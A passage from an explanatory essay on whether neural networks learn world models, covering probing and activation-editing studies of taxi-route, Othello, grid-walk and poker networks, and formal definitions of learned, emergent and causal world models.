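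The network can make illegal moves when the feature for the taxi's actual intersection weakens and unrelated activity in the same dimensions grows. Another intersection's feature can then become the strongest, and the network may choose a move that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Even when the correct feature is still strongest, the others can make an illegal move likely enough to be chosen.

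This is most common on rides unlike the training data. Training rides started a median of nine moves from their destination, compared with 32 for the rides used to reconstruct the map. The network also wanders, because it learned from random walks. Sometimes a taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its goal. Such situations account for 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the rides used to reconstruct the map, but for 57% of the rides that end in an illegal move.

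Editing the activations supports this account. Removing the unrelated activity just before an illegal move eliminated between 63% and 90% of the probability the network gave to illegal moves, depending on the type of failure, while random edits of the same size did far less. Adding the correct intersection's feature after every move raised the share of map-drawing rides with no illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. Most false streets in the 2024 drawing therefore probably come from the network failing to track the taxi's location, rather than from false streets in its own map.

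### Why compression fails when both routes end at the same place

The compression test seems to test whether a network recognises that two routes have reached the same intersection. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, each pair ending at the same intersection. In every pair, they could read the correct intersection from the network's activations at the end of both routes, yet the network failed the test on 94 of the pairs.

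The failures happen later, during the continuations. The test generates complete rides to the destination, which can be far away. If the network loses track of the taxi's location after one route but not the other, it allows a move in one case that it rejects in the other, and the pair fails.

The pass rule makes this very likely on long rides. Suppose each move had an independent 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold. With 30 continuations of 17 moves each, all 510 moves would have to avoid falling below it, and a pair would pass about 60% of the time. With continuations of 85 moves, there would be 2,550 moves, and a pair would pass about 8% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, but longer continuations still make a pass less likely.

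Beckmann and colleagues tested this by keeping 60 pairs of routes fixed and changing only the destination. The compression score fell from 0.98 for destinations up to four moves away to 0.17 for destinations more than 60 moves away, although both routes in every pair still decoded to the right intersection. Illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand.

A low compression score is therefore poor evidence that a network confuses the two routes where they meet. A high score can also mislead, because a network may give the same wrong continuations after both routes. Early in the training of a smaller network, the compression score reached 0.40 when fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on real streets.

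Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the reanalysis by early December 2026, but their definition suggests one. It judges a network by the continuations it generates, and this network still generates illegal ones. How reliably the network tracks its position depends on the whole ride, not only on the current intersection, so it treats equivalent histories differently. Continually correcting its position raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69, so nearly a third of the pairs still failed.

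The output tests accurately measure what the network does, which matters to someone who wants directions during roadworks. But they don't identify the faulty part, and the reconstructed map can lead readers to blame the wrong one. The internal tests can identify it, but only because the researchers already had a correct map to label the activations with. The internal tests also don't show how well the network will navigate.

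### Random walks and shortest paths

The reanalysis is much less favourable to the other two networks. The table gives Beckmann and colleagues' results for all three. An intersection counts as readable if they could identify it at least 90% of the time, and as controllable if teleportation to it worked in more than half of the cases they tried.

| Training routes | Readable intersections | Controllable intersections | Streets found by probing |
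| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% |

Apart from the difference in routes, the shortest-path network is much smaller than the random-walk network and was trained on far fewer rides. But the network trained on noisy shortest paths has the same design as the random-walk network and processed more tokens in total, counting repeats, so neither size nor the amount of training explains its poor results.

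Part of the difference also depends on how one reads the activations. In a separate check on the shortest-path network, an ordinary linear probe identified the current intersection 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the method based on averages. The activations therefore contain the position, as the 2024 probe had suggested. But the probe's directions were less effective than the averages for controlling the position. Teleportation worked 20.5% of the time with the probe's directions and 35.5% with the averages.

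A plausible reason for the difference is that a shortest-path ride gives little information about the streets it avoids. At each intersection only one or two moves lie on a good route, and a network can learn to make those moves without learning which others are legal. On a random walk any legal street might come next, so the network has to represent all of them. The shortest-path network's low legality scores therefore partly reflect what it learned to predict, as with the championship Othello network. Both taxi networks had a usable goal compass.

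Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues found a similar contrast on small grids in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025). They renamed the intersections in every sequence, so a network had to build each map from the walk in that sequence. The middle layers of a network trained on random walks contained the grid's coordinates. Erasing all the earlier direction tokens from the eighth of its 12 layers onward did not affect its ability to complete loops. Networks trained to output shortest paths depended on those tokens through all the layers. However, the training error for those networks covered only the answer, not the walk before it, so the routes weren't the only difference here either.

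### Training a network to predict its own next state

Ordinary training doesn't reward a transformer for compressing the past, because it can always look back at earlier tokens. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add such a reward. Let h be the activations in the last layer after some history. A small additional network g learns to predict the next activations h′ from h and the next token x:

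h′ ≈ g(h, x)

The main network trains on this error as well as on its usual one, which pushes it towards activations that are easy to update.

They prove that if h gives the right probabilities for the next token and g always gives the right h′, then h is a sufficient statistic for the entire future. This is because one can use h to choose a token, use g to get h′, and repeat, without looking at the history again. They call any sufficient statistic a belief state, which is a broader definition than a set of probabilities over hidden states. The theorem doesn't guarantee that h is compact, since a plain list of the tokens so far would also meet both conditions.

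The evidence for compactness is experimental. On the random-walk taxi data, the effective number of dimensions in the activations was 53 with the extra training and 160 without it. The compression score rose from 0.65 to 0.71, and the share of valid rides under heavy detours rose from 85% to 95%. Beckmann and colleagues measured a smaller improvement in compression for the same two networks, from 0.52 to 0.56, but the share of streets their probe recovered rose from 82% to 95%. The researchers imposed a rule for moving from state to state, so finding one afterwards is little evidence of what next-token prediction produces by itself.

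### Fine-tuning as a test

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the 2025 study by Vafa and three colleagues, tests a network by giving it a new task. They argue that a network that has learned the Othello board should tend to learn new functions of the board easily. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a trained network on 100 examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and measured how often the network gave the same label to two move orders that reach the same board, and how often it gave different labels to different boards.

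On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the Othello transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for separating different ones. A transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to play had apparently not given the network a tendency to generalise according to the board.

The score for separating boards is hard to interpret. The labels are random, so similar boards can have different labels, but a network that represents a board square by square will have nearly the same activations for two boards that differ in one disc. After only 100 examples, the network might well give both boards the same label even if it represents them correctly. Giving different labels to the same board is a clearer failure, because there is no difference in the board to justify it.

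The same study also tried more natural tasks, and the networks already trained to predict moves did better on them. One such transformer was 95.6% accurate at saying which colour had more discs on the board, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that started from scratch.

In the study's best-known experiment, a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted orbits almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search instead returned a different strange formula for each sample of solar systems, such as one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same procedure recovered Newton's law when the predictions came from a simple method given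 the true masses, positions and velocities.

Asking a network for the force is demanding because a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit. The force is proportional to that mass, but dividing by the mass to get the acceleration cancels it out. A heavy planet and a light one would trace almost the same path around a much heavier star, so a network could predict the orbits without representing the planet's mass. The researchers partly addressed this by supplying two correct force values from each test system and by trying pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the formulas were still wrong.

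The experiment is good evidence that a network can predict orbits accurately without learning Newton's law. It doesn't show that the network contains the strange formulas, because a formula search returns a formula even when the network's answers follow no simple law. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) start from this failure and study which built-in preferences lead transformers to learn physical laws.

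### Grouping places by their legal moves

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* also examines what the networks use to generalise, if not the board. Two different Othello boards can have the same legal next moves. After fine-tuning, the transformer scored 0.46 at separating such pairs and 0.63 at separating pairs with different legal moves. Networks fine-tuned to output the whole board often got some discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. The researchers suggest that the networks recover only "enough of" the board to determine the next move.

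In the town with four streets, this would mean treating B and C alike because north is the only way out of both. A network that merged them completely would have the wrong map, but a network can also place them close together while keeping them distinguishable. Beckmann and colleagues found this arrangement in the taxi network. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves, and 91% of the features were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. Yet they could identify almost every individual intersection.

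One advantage of this arrangement is that if the network briefly mistakes one intersection for another with the same exits, its next move is still legal, and it can use the recent positions to correct the mistake before it matters. The arrangement may also reflect how the network learned. Early in the training of a smaller taxi network, its features gave the exact set of legal moves for 98% of intersections, when only 22% of intersections were reliably readable. By the end, 99.6% were readable and the grouping had loosened slightly. Baumgartner and colleagues found a different order across the layers of their grid network, where earlier layers had clear coordinates and the last layers grouped corners, edges and central squares by their exits.

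Grouping by legal moves is therefore not evidence against a faithful map. But Beckmann and colleagues didn't fine-tune the taxi network on a new task, so it might have a faithful map and still rely on legal moves when it learns one. Fine-tuning it to predict the taxi's neighbourhood would test this directly, since intersections with the same exits occur all over Manhattan.

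## Grid walks and poker: when the world and the next token come apart

In Othello, the moves determine the board, and the board determines which moves are legal. This makes it hard to tell whether a network would represent parts of the world that its next prediction doesn't need, or what it would do if the moves left the world uncertain. Two newer test beds separate these questions. In a grid walk, an observer always knows where the walker is but needs only part of that information to predict the next step. In poker, a player needs to know the other players' cards but can't see them.

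### A walk that has to end on time

In 2026, researchers trained small networks on random walks across a grid. Each walk starts at the origin, moves one square left, right, up or down at each step, and must be at its endpoint after a fixed number of steps. All routes that meet these conditions are equally likely. The networks received only the moves, at most eight at a time.

In the first of three variants, the walk has to return to its starting square. In the second, it has to end four squares to the left or right of the start, and the network isn't told which. In the third, the walker also has to avoid obstacles.

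Suppose a walk of the first kind lasts 20 steps, and after eight steps the walker is at (3, 1). Every move changes both u = x + y and v = x − y by exactly 1. Here u is 4 and v is 2, and both must be zero after 12 more steps. Of the remaining changes to u, four must be increases and eight must be decreases. Of those to v, five must be increases and seven must be decreases. A move to the left lowers both u and v, and the two sets of changes are independent, so the probability that the next move is to the left is 8/12 × 7/12, or about 0.39.

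The general formula is

P(next move) = ¼ (1 + μΔu)(1 + νΔv)

where Δu and Δv are the changes the move makes, and μ and ν are the total changes still needed in u and v, divided by the number of steps left. In the example, μ is −4/12 and ν is −2/12.

The walker's position and the time determine the probabilities of everything that can still happen, but the probabilities for the next move depend only on the two ratios, μ and ν. A walker back at the start has μ = ν = 0, so each direction has a probability of ¼ whether 12 steps remain or two. With two steps left, the second move must reverse the first, whereas with 12 left it does so only about 30% of the time. In the obstacle variant, three different squares have exactly the same probabilities for the next move but different probabilities for later moves.

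In the second variant, the endpoint is hidden. If the walker is at (3, 1) with 12 steps left, there is a 98% chance the walk will end on the right. But this probability follows from the position and the time, so a network that represents both has all the information it needs.

### From the walker's position to its next move

The researchers trained 36 transformers with one or two layers, and all came within 0.015% of the best possible prediction error. After the first attention layer, the activations contained x/t, y/t and roughly log t, where t is the number of moves so far.

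An ordinary probe would show only that the activations contain this information, so the researchers also fitted a linear map in the opposite direction, from the three numbers to the activations. They first averaged the activations over all the routes that reach the same square at the same time. On squares and times left out of the fit, the map explained between 84% and 99% of the variation in these averages. Apart from differences between routes, which the averaging removed, the activations at this point contained little besides the three numbers.

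Attention produces these coordinates by averaging the moves so far with nearly equal weights. Left and right moves contribute opposite vectors, as do up and down. After "right, right, up, right", the average displacement is (¾, ¼), which is the position divided by four. A similar average over the network's position labels gives the time. Averaging discards the order of the moves, reducing the 65,536 possible sequences of eight moves to 81 squares. This shortcut doesn't work in Othello, because the discs that a move flips depend on the moves before it.

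Some of this may not require much learning. Attention in an untrained transformer is also usually close to an even average, and an average of the moves is enough to work out the position. Training adds codes in which opposite moves cancel, so the average keeps the position and drops details such as how many moves were horizontal.

The rest of the network turns the coordinates into odds for the next move. The researchers compared networks using linear CKA, a score that is 1 when two networks arrange the same set of states in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale. After attention, most pairs of variants scored between 0.95 and 0.97, about the same as pairs of networks trained on the same variant. One-layer networks trained with obstacles were less similar to the others, but still scored at least 0.72. The similarity between these one-layer networks and those trained on the first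 variant fell from 0.82 after attention to 0.43 after the next stage, where the odds for the next move became almost perfectly readable. A researcher who probed only near the output could therefore miss much of the world state, as in the RRXOR experiment, where no single layer was enough to recover the beliefs.

A deeper network might distinguish between squares with the same odds for the next move because later positions in the sequence could use the extra information. But in a one-layer transformer, later positions can't read anything the network computes after attention at an earlier move, so the extra information can't help with later predictions. The researchers suggest that the network still distinguishes between these squares because attention makes the full grid position easy to compute. If so, the readable world state is partly a by-product of the transformer's design.

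### The same predictions from recurrent networks

The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which can't look back at earlier moves. These networks predicted almost equally well, and even the worst came within 0.26% of the best possible error. To predict this well, a recurrent network has to carry the position and time forward in some form, and linear probes could recover both.

However, the three coordinates explained only 48% to 79% of the variation in the recurrent networks' activations. These networks mixed the position with other information at every stage, and it never stood out as it did after attention in the transformers.

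Whether a network must have a readable world model to predict well therefore depends on what "readable" means. A recurrent network has to keep track of the position and time, but it doesn't have to store them in separate coordinates. A transformer could even recompute them from the moves instead. In these experiments, a linear probe could read the world state in both kinds of network, but only the transformers had a stage devoted mostly to it.

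A network also won't necessarily use a tidy representation for a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* includes a simpler walk along a line of five positions, where each token means left, right or stay. The three middle positions have the same next-token probabilities, although they differ in how soon the walker can reach an end. Every type of network in the study always predicted a legal move.

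The researchers fine-tuned the networks on random labels, as they did for Othello. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 for treating alike the sequences that end at the same position, and 0.92 for separating different positions. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. All the networks were more likely to confuse positions that had the same legal moves. The tasks in the two studies are too different to compare directly, but the transformer's tidier coordinates on the grid don't guarantee that it will generalise by position.

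### What a player can know about hidden cards

Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker, shows what changes when the state is hidden. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king, and each of two players gets one card. If you hold the queen, your opponent is equally likely to have the jack or the king, so you have a 50% chance of holding the higher card. Now suppose your opponent always bets with a king and bluffs with a jack one time in three. If they bet, the chance that they have the king rises to 75%, and your chance of holding the higher card falls to 25%.

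The bet changes your belief about your opponent's card, but not the card itself. The correct belief also depends on how your opponent plays, because if they never bluffed, the bet would prove they had the king. Unlike in Othello, knowing the rules isn't enough, so a network would need to learn something about the players to hold the right belief.

*Emergent World Beliefs* treats poker as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent's actions help determine both the next hidden state and what the agent observes. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) describe an agent that updates its belief about the hidden state after every action and observation.

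Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a corridor of four squares with a goal on the third. The robot can tell only whether it has reached the goal. When it tries to move east or west, it succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise moves in the opposite direction. If a wall blocks it, it stays where it is. It starts with equal belief in squares 1, 2 and 4. If it tries to go east and doesn't see the goal, the probabilities become 10%, 45% and 45%. If the same thing happens again, they become about 10%, 16% and 74%, because a robot already at the eastern wall would usually stay there. They explain that this belief is a sufficient statistic for the robot's past actions and observations.

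Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, calls a POMDP "a controlled HMM". The poker network is trained on records of hands between simulated players with fixed strategies and has no control over the play. Its data therefore come from an ordinary hidden Markov model whose state includes all the cards, the betting so far and each player's style.

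### What the poker network represents

The researchers generated more than two million hands of six-player Texas Hold'em, in which each player has two private cards and everyone shares up to five face-up cards. The simulated players bet according to their estimated chance of winning and a randomly chosen style, which included how often they bluffed. The network was a GPT-2-style transformer with 87 million weights.

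Its training differed from ordinary next-token prediction. The researchers replaced some tokens in each record with a gap marker, put the missing tokens after an answer marker later in the record, and scored the network only on those answers. The network could therefore use later cards and bets to fill in an early bet, so the best information for that task differs from what a player could have known when the bet was made.

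The researchers first probed for a player's hand rank, such as "high card" or "pair". Linear probes were right about 80% of the time and nonlinear ones about 98%, usually with four categories to choose from. But a hand's rank depends only on the player's own cards and the shared ones, so it isn't hidden from anyone who can see those cards. The results were best in the early layers, where a nonlinear probe might be computing the rank from the cards. A comparison with an untrained network would help rule this out, but the researchers don't report one.

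The second test comes closer to testing for a belief. The researchers hid everyone's private cards except player one's and trained a nonlinear probe to predict that player's equity (the estimated chance of winning). Its predictions correlated at 0.59 with the simulated values, so they explained about a third of the variation. The equity information was also strongest in the early layers.

Equity summarizes what a player should expect given the hidden cards. A complete belief would assign a probability to each of the about 10¹⁵ ways to deal private cards to the other five players, far more values than the network's 768 activations per token in each layer. Much of a player's equity also comes from cards they can see, since a pair of aces is a strong hand whatever the others hold. A readout of the opponents' likely cards that changed correctly after each bet would be better evidence of a belief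 than equity is.

In the paper's appendix, the researchers prove that, when the players' strategies are fixed, the probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief. They use this to argue that linear probes should work. But the proof shows that predictions are linear in the belief, which doesn't imply that the belief is linear in the activations. The researchers also predict that editing a belief should change the network's actions, but they don't report any such edits, so the poker study has no equivalent of flipping an Othello disc or moving the taxi.

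In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) ran this kind of test on existing language models. In a larger Kuhn poker game with three players and 20 cards, linear probes on the models' activations predicted an opponent's secret card better than random guessing or always choosing the most common card. In a simpler repeated game, a linear predictor given only the raw information in the prompt was close to chance at identifying the opponent's type, which suggests that the probes on the activations were detecting something the models had computed.

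The beliefs didn't update very well, though. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in the decoded belief with the change that Bayes' rule required, and in poker the correlation fell to less than half its initial value by the third turn. They then pushed the activations towards a stronger card for the opponent and checked whether the models' choices moved closer to those they made when the opponent really had one. For one model, gpt-oss-20B, this happened about half the time, no better than chance. The same method worked in around 70% of trials in the repeated game. These were general-purpose language models following a prompt, so a network trained on poker might rely more on its beliefs.

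### Where each study assumes hidden dynamics

*Emergent World Beliefs* defines a world model as something inside the network that changes in step with the "latent state/dynamics" behind the data. The network's predictions should be a function of it, typically a linear one. This definition presupposes a hidden Markov model, in the strong reading of that phrase.

The experiments require less than the definition does, because one can label a hand as a pair or estimate its equity at a single moment without knowing how the state changes over time. If a world model only has to be a readable state, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose, the hand-rank result could count as a simple example. Under the poker study's own definition, the researchers would also have to track a decoded belief through a hand and compare its changes with the correct ones, as Sobotka and colleagues did. That comparison requires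 the probabilities of different bets given each hidden card, whereas training a probe to guess the card requires only the card.

The strong reading also fits the grid walks, but there it is a result rather than part of a definition. The researchers calculated from the rules of the walk that position and time are enough to predict the future, then found those coordinates in the networks. Anyone can work out the walker's position by adding up the moves, so it isn't hidden, and the claim that a network represents it doesn't require it to be. As with the Othello board, the correct label for the position would be the same even if the walker chose its steps based on its whole history.

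## A definition of a world model that does not mention sequences

In most of the experiments so far, a researcher works out what the world is like, reads a description of it from a network's activations, and checks whether the two agree. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg turn this comparison into a definition. The definition does not refer to what came before or what comes next, so it applies to a photograph as easily as to a list of moves.

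### Two routes to the same description

The paper's first example is a neural network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, W, is a real living room. A camera turns the room into an image, and this mapping is called the observation function, α. The image is the network's input, X, and the commands to the motors are its output, Y. We can split the network into a first part, f₁, which computes activations, Z, from the image, and a second part, f₂, which computes the motor commands from those activations.

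The world model, M, is a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. There are two ways to arrive at it. One is to look at the room and mark the position on the plan, a function we can call φ. The other is to take the camera's image, run the first part of the network, and read the position from the activations with a probe, g. The activations contain the world model if both routes give the same result for every state w of the world:

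φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Mathematicians draw these functions as arrows and say that the diagram "commutes" when all routes from one point to another give the same result. If the robot is beside the sofa but the probe places it by the door, the diagram doesn't commute.

The equation also limits what M can describe. If two rooms produce the same image, the network computes the same activations for both, so the probe gives the same output. M therefore can't include a sock hidden behind the sofa. It also can't include the hidden state of Mess3, because the letters never fully determine that state. M could include an ideal observer's belief about the state, since the letters determine that belief, but only if we accept Bayesian updating as a simple enough way to describe the world.

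### Digits and clock arithmetic

Nothing in the equation refers to time, and X doesn't have to be a sequence. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. The input is a 28 × 28 image, or 784 numbers, and the output is a confidence for each of the ten digits. The world is a lot of people drawing digits with pen and paper, and α is whatever process turned their drawings into image files. Nobody could write down either one mathematically, but we know that each person was trying to draw a particular digit, which is enough to define a φ.

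Renumbering the pixels wouldn't matter either, because a linear function of the pixels stays linear. By contrast, the causal states of the riverbank picture changed with the order in which a network read the pixels.

The other example is addition modulo n, which works like a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). Here W is the set of ordered pairs of numbers, and α writes them as vectors. This world has no process that could move it from one state to another, so there is nothing for a hidden Markov model to describe. A list of Othello moves also fits the definition, with the board as M, but it is only one of many kinds of input.

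### Why the maps have to be simple

If g could be any function, every network would satisfy the definition, because we could pick an arbitrary g and define φ as whatever comes out of the longer route. Even with a sensible φ, a very complicated g might compute M by itself, which is the familiar worry about nonlinear probes.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require both maps to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. For g, the class might be linear functions, the values of single neurons, or very small neural networks. For φ, it might be functions a person can understand, which in practice often means whatever human labellers can judge.

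A tiny network shows how this works. It receives two cells, a and b, and a switch, k, each of which is 0 or 1. It must output 1 if the cells differ and the switch is on, and 0 otherwise. Suppose its activations keep a, b and k and add one more number:

t = max(0, a + b − 1)

This is 1 when both cells are 1, and otherwise 0. The output is then

y = max(0, (a + b − 2t) + k − 1)

The part in brackets is 1 if the cells differ and 0 if they match, so a linear probe can use the activations to tell whether the cells differ.

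No linear probe on the input could detect whether the two cells differ. Any linear function of the cells has the same total over the two matching cases, (0, 0) and (1, 1), as over the two differing cases, (0, 1) and (1, 0). A function that output 0 when the cells match and 1 when they differ would have totals of 0 and 2. Using a cut-off doesn't help, because the function would have to be above it in both differing cases and below it in both matching ones, which would again make the totals unequal.

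### "Learned": more than the input already gives

Requiring simple maps doesn't exclude every trivial case. If M has only one possible value, the diagram commutes for any network. More realistically, M might describe something that is easy to read directly from the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "learned" only if no function in a class as simple as the probe's can produce the same description from the input.

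The tiny network learns whether the cells differ. A linear probe can also recover cell a from the activations, but a is already in the input, so it isn't learned. In Othello, the list of moves already shows which squares are occupied, so the interesting part is the colours of the discs.

This condition is stricter than it looks. Word vectors support analogies, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landing near "queen", but a linear summary of how often words occur near each other gives much of the same structure. If a network received those counts as input, finding countries and capitals in its activations would be little evidence that it had learned them. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found linear maps of places and dates in language models, and for this reason Li, Viégas and Wattenberg want more evidence before calling those maps "learned".

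It isn't obvious how to apply the condition there, though, because a language model's input is a prompt, not a table of counts. If every city were a single token, a linear function of the input could assign each token its latitude, so latitude would never count as learned. That function would be a list of answers and wouldn't work for a city missing from the list. A fairer test would fit one probe to the input and another to the activations, then compare them on cities left out of the fitting. The definition, however, requires only that a suitable function exist, even if no one could find it from a sample.

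The second example comes from physics. Suppose a network receives only the successive positions of a pendulum making small swings, and a probe finds the pendulum's velocity in its activations. If x is one position, x′ the next, ω the angle through which the cycle advances between them, and v the velocity in suitable units, then

x′ = x cos ω + v sin ω, so v = (x′ − x cos ω) / sin ω

The velocity is a weighted sum of two numbers in the input, and the network needn't have learned anything to make it readable.

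A theorem by Floris Takens extends this to a large class of systems. If n numbers describe a system's state, then under mild conditions 2n + 1 successive observations of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct that state, up to a smooth and reversible change of coordinates. Finding a distorted copy of the whole system inside a network is therefore weaker evidence of learning than it may seem, because the observations given to the network can already contain such a copy. But the reconstruction is usually not linear, so a linear probe that recovers the original coordinates of a more complicated system may still have found something the network learned.

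Comparing the input with the activations can also be unfair if one has far more numbers than the other, because a linear function of more numbers is more flexible. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest comparing the network with a random function that produces as many activations, much as the 2022 Othello study did with an untrained network.

### "Emergent": more than the output asks for

A network trained to rate the sentiment of reviews will surely represent sentiment somewhere, because it has to output it. To exclude such cases, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "emergent" only if no simple function of the output recovers it. (They don't mean that it appears suddenly during training, another common meaning of the word.) In the digit network, the digit fails this condition because the output gives a confidence for each digit.

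In the tiny network, "they differ" counts as emergent because of the switch. When the switch is off, the output is 0 whether or not the cells differ. If we removed the switch and asked only whether the cells differ, the network would still learn this fact, but it would no longer be emergent.

### "Causal": the output has to depend on it

A world model can be learned and emergent without affecting the output. If M determines the whole output, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call it "causally complete". They doubt that anyone will find a complete world model in ChatGPT but think it may be possible to find one in a network that does modular addition. In the tiny network, "they differ" and the switch are together causally complete. The pair also counts as learned, even though the network only copies the switch, so the parts of a model are worth checking separately.

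For larger networks they use a weaker condition, in which M determines only some aspect of the output. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", which Alec Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. This neuron's activity alone predicted whether a review was positive or negative as accurately as the best methods of the time. When the researchers held the neuron at 0 while the network generated text, the text was negative, and when they held it at 1, the text was positive. The neuron affects the sentiment of the text without determining the next character.

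The model still counts as emergent even though the sentiment can be read from the output, because the definition only rules out information that is simple to read there. Judging the sentiment of a passage takes a human reader, whereas the probe only has to look at one neuron.

Establishing this kind of dependence requires editing the network's activations, not just observing them on ordinary inputs. Suppose the tiny network's activations also held a second record of whether the cells differ, which the output never used. On every real input, that record would predict the output as well as the one the network uses, so only an edit could distinguish them. If both cells are 1 and the switch is on, changing t from 1 to ½ makes the network output 1, as if the cells differed, while changing the unused record does nothing. No input makes t equal to ½, which is why Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend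 testing the dependence on activations that ordinary inputs don't produce.

Editing Z is more complicated in a transformer, because Z must include the activations at every position after some layer to carry everything the output depends on, apart from what later layers add. The Othello researchers instead edited only the activations at the latest position, across several layers. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat this as edits to several different Zs, each containing a version of the board.

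### "Local": true of some worlds only

In the tiny network, "they differ" determines the output by itself when the switch is on and has no effect when the switch is off. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "local" if it holds only for some of the states the world can be in. Their example is a language model that tracked the situation in short texts from one narrow domain, with no evidence that the same representation had any effect when the model processed other kinds of text. They suspect that local models are the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

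Jacob Andreas, who worked on that study, describes the texts in a talk, *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024). Some are instructions about beakers of coloured liquid, such as pouring one into another and then mixing. Others are text adventures in which a player opens doors and picks things up. A linear probe got an object's complete state right about 75% of the time for the beakers and 95% to 97% for the adventures.

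### What the definition leaves open

Few networks would satisfy the equation exactly, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require the two routes to agree only to a good approximation, and how good depends on the context. They think that accuracy well above chance can be reasonable evidence, even if it is far from perfect. But chance is easy to beat in the beaker experiment. Andreas reports that assuming the beakers never change already gets 63% right, so the probe added only 12 or 13 percentage points. Much of that gain might come from shallow facts, such as whether the text had applied the word "empty" to a beaker, though none of the shallow rules the researchers tried did quite as well as the probe.

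The choice of simple functions matters just as much. If we also allow products of two inputs, then a + b − 2ab is 1 when the cells differ and 0 when they match. "They differ" can now be read from the input, so it no longer counts as learned, although the network is the same. We therefore have to specify the class of functions when we say that a network has learned something. The same is true when we say that it contains a world model, as the failure of the black-and-white probes in Othello showed.

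"Human-interpretable" is even vaguer. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg admit that nobody has a full list of such functions and that even familiar ones, like "is grammatical", are hard to formalise. If a network organises its data by a regularity that people have no concept for, its activations might not contain a world model under this definition until somebody learns to describe it.

### The view that a world model must predict what actions do

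Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also deliberately left out the effects of actions, which in reinforcement learning are the main point. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an approximation to the probabilities

P(next state s′ | current state s, action a)

and explicitly contrast this with representations of the state alone, such as the Othello board. They then prove that a sufficiently general agent must have such a model, even if nobody built one into it.

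A general agent here is one that can pursue any goal of up to n steps, with a chance of success always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The proof uses the agent's choices to estimate the probabilities of events in the world. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7. We give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can move left first and succeed if the door then opens at most six times in ten presses, or move right first and succeed if the door opens more than six times. Going right has a 65% chance of success and going left 35%, so a good agent goes right. If we change "six" to "seven", going left has a 62% chance, so a good agent goes left. We can infer from this switch that the probability is near 0.7.

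Longer goals give finer measurements. If p is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door, with δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.007 when n is 10,001. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that considers only the next state can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, their method recovered the probabilities with low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

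The result is stronger than the good regulator theorem. As Richens and colleagues point out, the "model" in that theorem could be a policy that takes the same action in every state. Their own proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that the agent needs to master far fewer goals. Agents that act at random must also learn about the world, but the guarantee for them requires δ below ½.

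"Contain" means something different here. The proof applies to any policy that succeeds often enough, including one stored as a table of goals and responses. Such a table would hold enough information to reconstruct the world, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg wouldn't call it a model, for the same reason they reject the tic-tac-toe table. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model exists, not that the agent plans with it. The theorem also assumes a world with states, actions and fixed transition probabilities, so it can't show whether world models in general need that structure. It doesn't cover a digit classifier, which has no goals to choose between.

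Richens and colleagues argue that the way researchers confirm a representation found by probing, which is to edit it and check that the behaviour changes consistently, risks assuming the causal world model it is supposed to establish. That would be a problem if researchers took the consistency for granted, but in the Othello experiments they measured it, and the edits could have failed to produce it.

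Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require less because they want a minimal definition and think even senses of "model" much weaker than the causal ones are interesting enough to include. They would welcome a testable criterion for whether a network simulates the effects of actions, but leave it to future work. A minimal definition seems right for the question about photographs. If a world model had to predict the effects of actions, the digit network couldn't have one, whatever its activations contained. But a network that passes their test might be unable to predict the next state, so a claim that a network meets their definition shouldn't be given the weight of a claim that it meets the stronger one.

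### Maps, orreries and simulators

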